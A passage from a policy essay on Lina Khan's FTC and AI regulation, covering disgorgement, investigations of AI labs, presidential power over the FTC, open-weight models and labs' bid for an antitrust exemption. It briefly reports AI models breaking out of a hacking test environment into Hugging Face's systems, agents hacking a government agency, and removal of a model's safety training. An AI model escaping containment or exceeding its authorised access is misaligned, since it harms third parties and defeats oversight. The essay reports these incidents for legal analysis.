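The Rite Aid case fits the unfairness test well. The FTC could point to people whom staff had wrongly accused, which is the kind of evidence of harm it lacked in Rytr. Most customers did not know about the system and so could not avoid it. Rite Aid had not measured the system's accuracy, so it could hardly prove that the benefits outweighed the harm. The company disputed the allegations and said the system was a pilot it had already ended, but it accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

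It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell its suppliers to do the same. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms built from data that a company unlawfully obtained or kept. Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of the data's value, because the model has already been trained on it. Before Khan arrived, the FTC had imposed the same remedy on the photo app Everalbum, which had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition.

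The remedy is simple when a company has built one algorithm from one collection of photos, but much harder to apply to a large language model. Suppose a lab unlawfully kept some customers' conversations, which made up one word in every 10,000 of its model's training data. Training spreads the influence of each text across billions of parameters, so engineers cannot find and remove the part that came from those conversations. Retraining the model without them might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper "unlearning" methods are meant to suppress what the model learned, but researchers have often recovered the material with reworded questions or a little further training.

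Copies also make deletion hard to enforce. A lab cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and other developers may have trained their own systems on its output. A court would probably ask whether destroying a whole model is proportionate to a small amount of tainted data. A severe penalty is useful because a fine smaller than the value of the data will not deter anyone. None of these cases involved a large language model, so the threat to AI labs remains mostly untested.

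### The 2023 investigation of OpenAI

In July 2023 the Washington Post published the FTC's investigative letter to OpenAI. The agency asked where the company got its training data, how it tested and adjusted its models, and how it handled false statements about real people. It also requested records of complaints and details of a March 2023 bug that exposed some users' chat titles and payment information.

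The FTC's interest in harm to people's reputations was unusual. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud may never have used it and can do little to prevent the error. At a House hearing, a Republican member asked Khan why the FTC was getting involved in defamation, which is normally a matter for state law. She replied that the agency was looking for substantial injury to people, which can take many forms. Her reading of the unfairness test is defensible, although the FTC would still have had to weigh the injury against the chatbot's benefits.

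No complaint or settlement from the investigation has become public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the company followed the law and would cooperate.

### Rules, studies and warnings

Khan's FTC also did a good deal of work on AI that did not lead to a case. In a June 2022 report on using AI against online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, it warned Congress that the tools could be inaccurate and biased, and could encourage more surveillance. That August it began work on a rule about commercial surveillance, the large-scale collection and sale of personal data, and asked the public about discrimination by algorithms, but it never proposed a rule.

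The FTC used non-binding guidance and comments to discourage some uses of data. In February 2024 it warned companies that want to train AI on customers' data against quietly rewriting their terms of service. In comments to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, it suggested that training on creators' work without permission might sometimes be an unfair method of competition as well as a copyright problem.

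The FTC ran a contest for ways to detect or prevent voice cloning, which scammers can use to imitate a relative on the phone. The impersonation rule that Ferguson cited in Rytr took effect in April 2024. It prohibits impersonating businesses and government, and the agency proposed extending it to individuals.

Algorithmic pricing raised both consumer protection and competition questions. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to explain surveillance pricing, which uses personal data to set different prices for different customers. Staff reported early findings in January 2025, including that sellers could use a shopper's location and mouse movements. The agency also joined the Justice Department in a court filing against landlords who used rent-setting software from Yardi. The agencies argued that competitors can break the law by agreeing to use the same pricing algorithm, even if they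 sometimes depart from its recommendations. The Justice Department made a similar argument about the software company RealPage, which it sued in August 2024.

In January 2025, four days before Khan's chairmanship ended, the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users. Ferguson refused to attend the meeting that approved the referral. He argued that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The FTC published few details, so it is hard to judge who was right.

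### What continued under Ferguson

Ferguson kept the part of Khan's programme that dealt with false claims. The decision to set aside the Rytr order cites the DoNotPay settlement as an example of proper enforcement. The lawsuits over online shops continued and ended in 2025 with bans and redress, according to BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. That April, the agency brought a new case against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate although a test had found it 53% accurate on general writing.

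He was less interested in holding developers responsible for what their customers might do, and the FTC also removed several of Khan's blog posts about AI from its website. But in September 2025 he opened a 6(b) study of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Snap, to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. He had opposed the complaint against Snap eight months earlier, but the two positions are compatible because opening a study doesn't involve accusing a company of wrongdoing.

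In July 2026, Ferguson's FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his dissent in Rytr, where he warned that the government was interfering with a tool for speech, because an agency that judges the political slant of a chatbot's answers is open to the same objection.

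### The 2026 probe and the president's power over the FTC

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI labs. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covered METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation had begun that summer, and in mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

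The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the day the company was pitching its share offering to investors. The FTC also sent demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

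Much of this resembles what Khan's FTC asked OpenAI in 2023, yet she told an interviewer to take the investigation with "a huge grain of salt". She explained in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that Ferguson had openly said that President Trump alone decides what the agency does. She still wanted AI companies to be investigated. OpenAI had just disclosed a second hack of an Australian government agency, and Khan said that chief executives were describing their agents as going rogue when reports suggested they had known this could happen. Weak safeguards are harder to defend legally if a company already knew of the danger.

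The Supreme Court had recently strengthened her point about the president. Since 1914 the FTC Act had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Trump fired Commissioner Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the firing was lawful. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and struck down the FTC's removal protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

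None of this proves that the 2026 probe is improper. The FTC has good reasons to ask about security incidents, and Khan offered no evidence that the White House had chosen the targets. But a president can now fire commissioners who refuse to open or drop a case. This is a problem for Khan's approach, because the more conduct Section 5 covers, the more choice a president has over which companies to pursue.

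Khan also called on Congress to legislate on AI, as it had for railways, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. A detailed statute could set clearer requirements for AI companies, but if Congress left enforcement to the FTC, the president would still control the commissioners.

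## Open models, extinction risk and the labs' request for an antitrust exemption

In November 2023 the hosts of *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast, asked Khan about the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. She said she was grateful that existential risk was not her job, and turned to the harms AI was already causing. Later in the interview she put her p(doom), an informal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at about 15%.

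Khan's offhand figure is imprecise because it doesn't specify what counts as doom or by when. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a more careful question that autumn. The median answer was 5% and the average was about 14%, close to Khan's. Her answer shows that she did not dismiss the risk, but we can infer little about her policies from it. Congress gave the FTC powers over commerce, not extinction risk, so she could have taken a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe literally and still made fake reviews a priority.

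### Licences and open-weight models

Khan is wary of rules that the leading AI companies want for themselves. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. Licensing can shut out rivals even if officials run it fairly, because much of the cost of a licence is fixed. If testing, audits and legal work cost $30 million per model, a lab with $15 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it on each licence, but a start-up that has raised $40 million would have too little left to train a model.

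The large companies may also influence the rules. In *Lina Khan on AI and More*, Krugman (2026) asked Khan whether the government might write rules and contracts to suit big companies with friends in the White House. She saw "a very serious risk of capture", in which officials would serve the firms they were supposed to regulate and start-ups with better ideas would lose out.

A licensing law can avoid some of this by covering only models above a certain level of capability, as Altman proposed. That would exempt most start-ups, but not a challenger that has nearly caught up with the leaders, the company most likely to put pressure on them. This is a problem for Khan because the challenger's model would be nearly as dangerous as the leaders' models, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the licence.

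Her FTC saw more promise in models that anyone can run. In July 2024 its technology staff published a post, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models". The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so that others can run or modify it. Open weights differ from open source, which in software means that people can see the source code and use it for any purpose. A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data secret and restricting its use. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

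FTC staff thought open-weight models could encourage innovation, lower costs and give consumers more choice, as open-source software had. They conceded that these benefits were not guaranteed and that the models posed new challenges. Khan was more enthusiastic. She told start-up founders that month that open-weight models could free them from dependence on closed developers and cloud companies. She still held this view in 2026, when she told Krugman that open models could be "an input into more competition". She thinks the evidence shows that monopolies are good at improving existing technology, but that breakthroughs usually come from outsiders.

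Wired reported in October 2025 that the FTC, by then under Ferguson, had removed the post and redirected its address to a general page. The removal was odd because the White House had endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan three months earlier. The post had never been binding, so removing it did not change anyone's legal obligations.

The main safety objection to open weights is that a developer cannot recall them. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can block a dangerous user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI paused a release because the model did not meet its standards for staying within its authorisation, according to IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026). If OpenAI had published the weights before finding the problem, it could have done little about the copies. Users can also remove an open model's safety training, as researchers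 did with a version of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

Supporters of open models reply that the relevant risk is the risk these models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency used this test in July 2024 and advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. Supporters also argue that outside researchers can examine an open model for faults, and that a handful of companies should not decide who may use AI.

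That was a good answer for the models of 2024, but it is weaker for a model that can break into a company's servers by itself, since few people could do that before. A developer could compromise by running a new model on its own servers for some months, then publishing the weights for start-ups to use only if no serious problem had appeared.

### The case for letting rivals slow down together

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this breach the most prominent of several such incidents.

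That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had already secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill at one stage of that year's negotiations, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

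The labs have a serious argument. Each might be willing to spend six more months testing a model if the others did the same, but a lab that waits alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. The obvious solution is an agreement to wait, but the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled against the society and refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

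Executives who break this law can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. In September 2026, customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accusing them of illegally coordinating a slowdown, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since each is free to slow down by itself. Even so, the lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a concrete reason to advise against discussing release dates with a rival.

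But the labs can do a good deal without an exemption. They can lobby Congress together for a law that makes everyone slow down, which would remove the need for an agreement. They can usually share security research and develop common tests, provided they do not use the meetings to fix prices or divide up customers. They would need an exemption mainly for a private agreement about the pace of development. Amodei could reply that Congress is unlikely to pass a law within six months, but that is a reason for a narrow, temporary exemption with government officials present at the talks, rather than a broad one.

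Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. Alvaro Bedoya, who served on the FTC with Khan, described the request as "a call for the creation of a cartel of billionaire AI companies" and pointed to the threat these companies face from open models.

However, a pact among four American labs would not bind the developers of open-weight models, who could use the pause to catch up. The four labs would therefore give up part of their lead, which a cartel would not normally want to do. The suspicion that they are acting as a cartel is more plausible if they also obtain licensing rules that hold back everyone else, because they could then slow down without losing customers.

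Khan's own position on the exemption is less clear than Bedoya's. On September 13, the same day as his post, she posted about AI and the law and warned against letting talk of "new legal regimes" distract from enforcement. In October, she was answering a question about which laws apply when AI systems hack other organisations, not replying to Amodei, when she told ABC News that the idea of "some blanket exemption from the laws on the books" was "totally laughable". Her distrust of self-regulation suggests she would oppose the antitrust exemption, but she did not reject it in either remark.

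### Penny sweets and the race to release

In her September post, Khan suggested dealing with a race by enforcing existing law instead. Wright (2026), in *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, quotes her as writing that the authorities can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She added that the ban on unfair methods of competition could cover developers who behave dangerously while knowing that rivals may feel compelled to follow. On this view the labs do not need permission to cooperate, because the government can stop whichever company is pressuring the others to race.

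She relied on *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court case. Keppel made cheap sweets for children and hid a penny in a few of the wrappers, so that a child who found one got the sweet for free. Other manufacturers, who thought it wrong to teach children to gamble, lost sales to those who did it. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop.

The Court upheld the order, although the scheme involved no monopoly or fraud, because honest competitors would lose business unless they adopted "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt". But the justices did not think that Congress had authorised the FTC to censor the morals of business people or to protect companies from merely troublesome competition.

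Suppose three labs each test new agents for three months, and a fourth releases one after a week. Corporate customers move to the fourth lab, and the others cut their testing to win them back. To use *Keppel*, the FTC would first have to show that the early release was a way of competing for customers. It would then need evidence, ideally internal emails about a rival's launch date, that the other labs lost business because of the release or cut their testing to avoid losing it.

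The moral compulsion would be harder to prove. The FTC could cite the labs' published safety policies and staff who objected to shorter testing. The defendant would answer that a lab that drops its policy after losing a few contracts was never under a powerful compulsion. It could also deny that the labs shared a standard. Many Americans in 1934 already disapproved of selling children a gamble, and state laws restricted lotteries, whereas AI developers do not agree on how many weeks of testing an agent needs. A quick release also gives customers a useful product sooner.

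A modern court might not follow *Keppel* very far. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC case against DuPont and other makers of a petrol additive. Because the companies had not colluded, the court required evidence that they had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason for their conduct. A lab that released an agent early because customers wanted it would have such a reason. Khan's FTC tried to revive the broader reading in a 2022 policy statement, but since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute.

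*Keppel* also fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. OpenAI was testing its models internally, not offering them to customers, so the FTC would struggle to describe the escape as a method of competition. A claim for negligence or trespass would fit better. *Keppel* best suits a case where documents prove that a lab's managers knew an agent was unsafe and released it anyway to get ahead. Even then, the FTC would normally win only an order to stop, and the lab would probably have replaced the agent with a newer one by that time.

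### The White House "constitution" and the call for a statute

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of large technology companies signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to use internal controls and external audits to check the safety of their AI. President Trump called it a "constitution". Although the accord was voluntary, ABC News reported that he considered it "morally" binding. He also promised "group policing", in which the companies would watch each other. If that included agreeing to delay a rival's product, it would raise the same antitrust problem as Amodei's proposal.

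Khan dismissed the accord on ABC five days later and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She said that social media companies had also promised to police themselves, and that Meta had then concealed evidence that its products harmed children. In her New York Times essay that week, she proposed enforcing existing law instead.

In the interview, she said investigators should first find out what the companies knew about their systems, then decide whether the companies, and "maybe even" particular executives, were liable. In The Capitol Forum's *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, a former AI regulator compares this to the tobacco cases, which depended less on how cigarettes worked than on what executives knew and hid.

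After that, she said, "Congress needs to legislate". This is consistent with her older argument if that argument was only that existing laws apply to AI, since those laws can still leave gaps. It is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that existing law is enough, which is how her supporters sometimes interpret "no AI exemption".

Existing law looks weak in at least two areas, disclosure and product liability. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Union's AI Office as well as to the public, but the Institute for Law & AI cites assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. Nobody can sue over an incident that a company keeps secret. Product liability was the first item on Khan's list, but judges still have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, according to the Financial Times' *How to close AI’s accountability loophole*. They may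 eventually decide that it is, though several generations of models could come out while the appeals continue.

Lawsuits also mostly come after the damage. This is tolerable for a misleading advertisement, where the company can refund its customers, but not for the kind of catastrophe to which Khan once gave a 15% chance. Of the statutes she mentioned as models for AI, railway law mainly required companies to charge fair rates and serve customers equally, which suits her worries about market power. Laws on medicines and nuclear power make companies get approval before they sell a drug or run a reactor. Such licensing tends to favour companies that can afford the process.

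She did not explain how Congress could copy those laws without shutting out start-ups. It could, for example, require approval only for the most dangerous capabilities and have public laboratories do the testing for free. This would reduce the cost to a small company, though not the delay.

Khan may at least get the investigations she wants. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies. Committees can issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, which matters to Khan because she does not trust the FTC's current investigation. Any new statute would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

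### Agreement with the populist right

Some Republicans admired Khan before this dispute. JD Vance, then a senator, said in February 2024 that she was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a good job. Matt Gaetz, then a congressman, was among the "Khanservatives" who liked her hostility to large technology companies.

Ferguson's reaction to Amodei's proposal resembled Khan's warning about capture. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", Godoy reported. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers.

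Some conservatives share Khan's preference for existing law. Pearce argued in *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? ‘Please give me a monopoly’* that ordinary trespass law already makes OpenAI liable for the cost of Hugging Face's investigation, even if its models stole nothing. He wanted the authorities to make a public example of the company. His article appeared in the Washington Examiner, which had attacked Khan's record the same year.

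Khan and Ferguson agree on little beyond their suspicion of the labs. Ferguson objected to the regulations as well as the exemption, while Khan wants Congress to regulate AI as it did medicines and nuclear power. Ferguson also told his audience that the president would set federal AI policy. Two weeks later Trump chose the voluntary accord, which Khan called "an enormous mistake".
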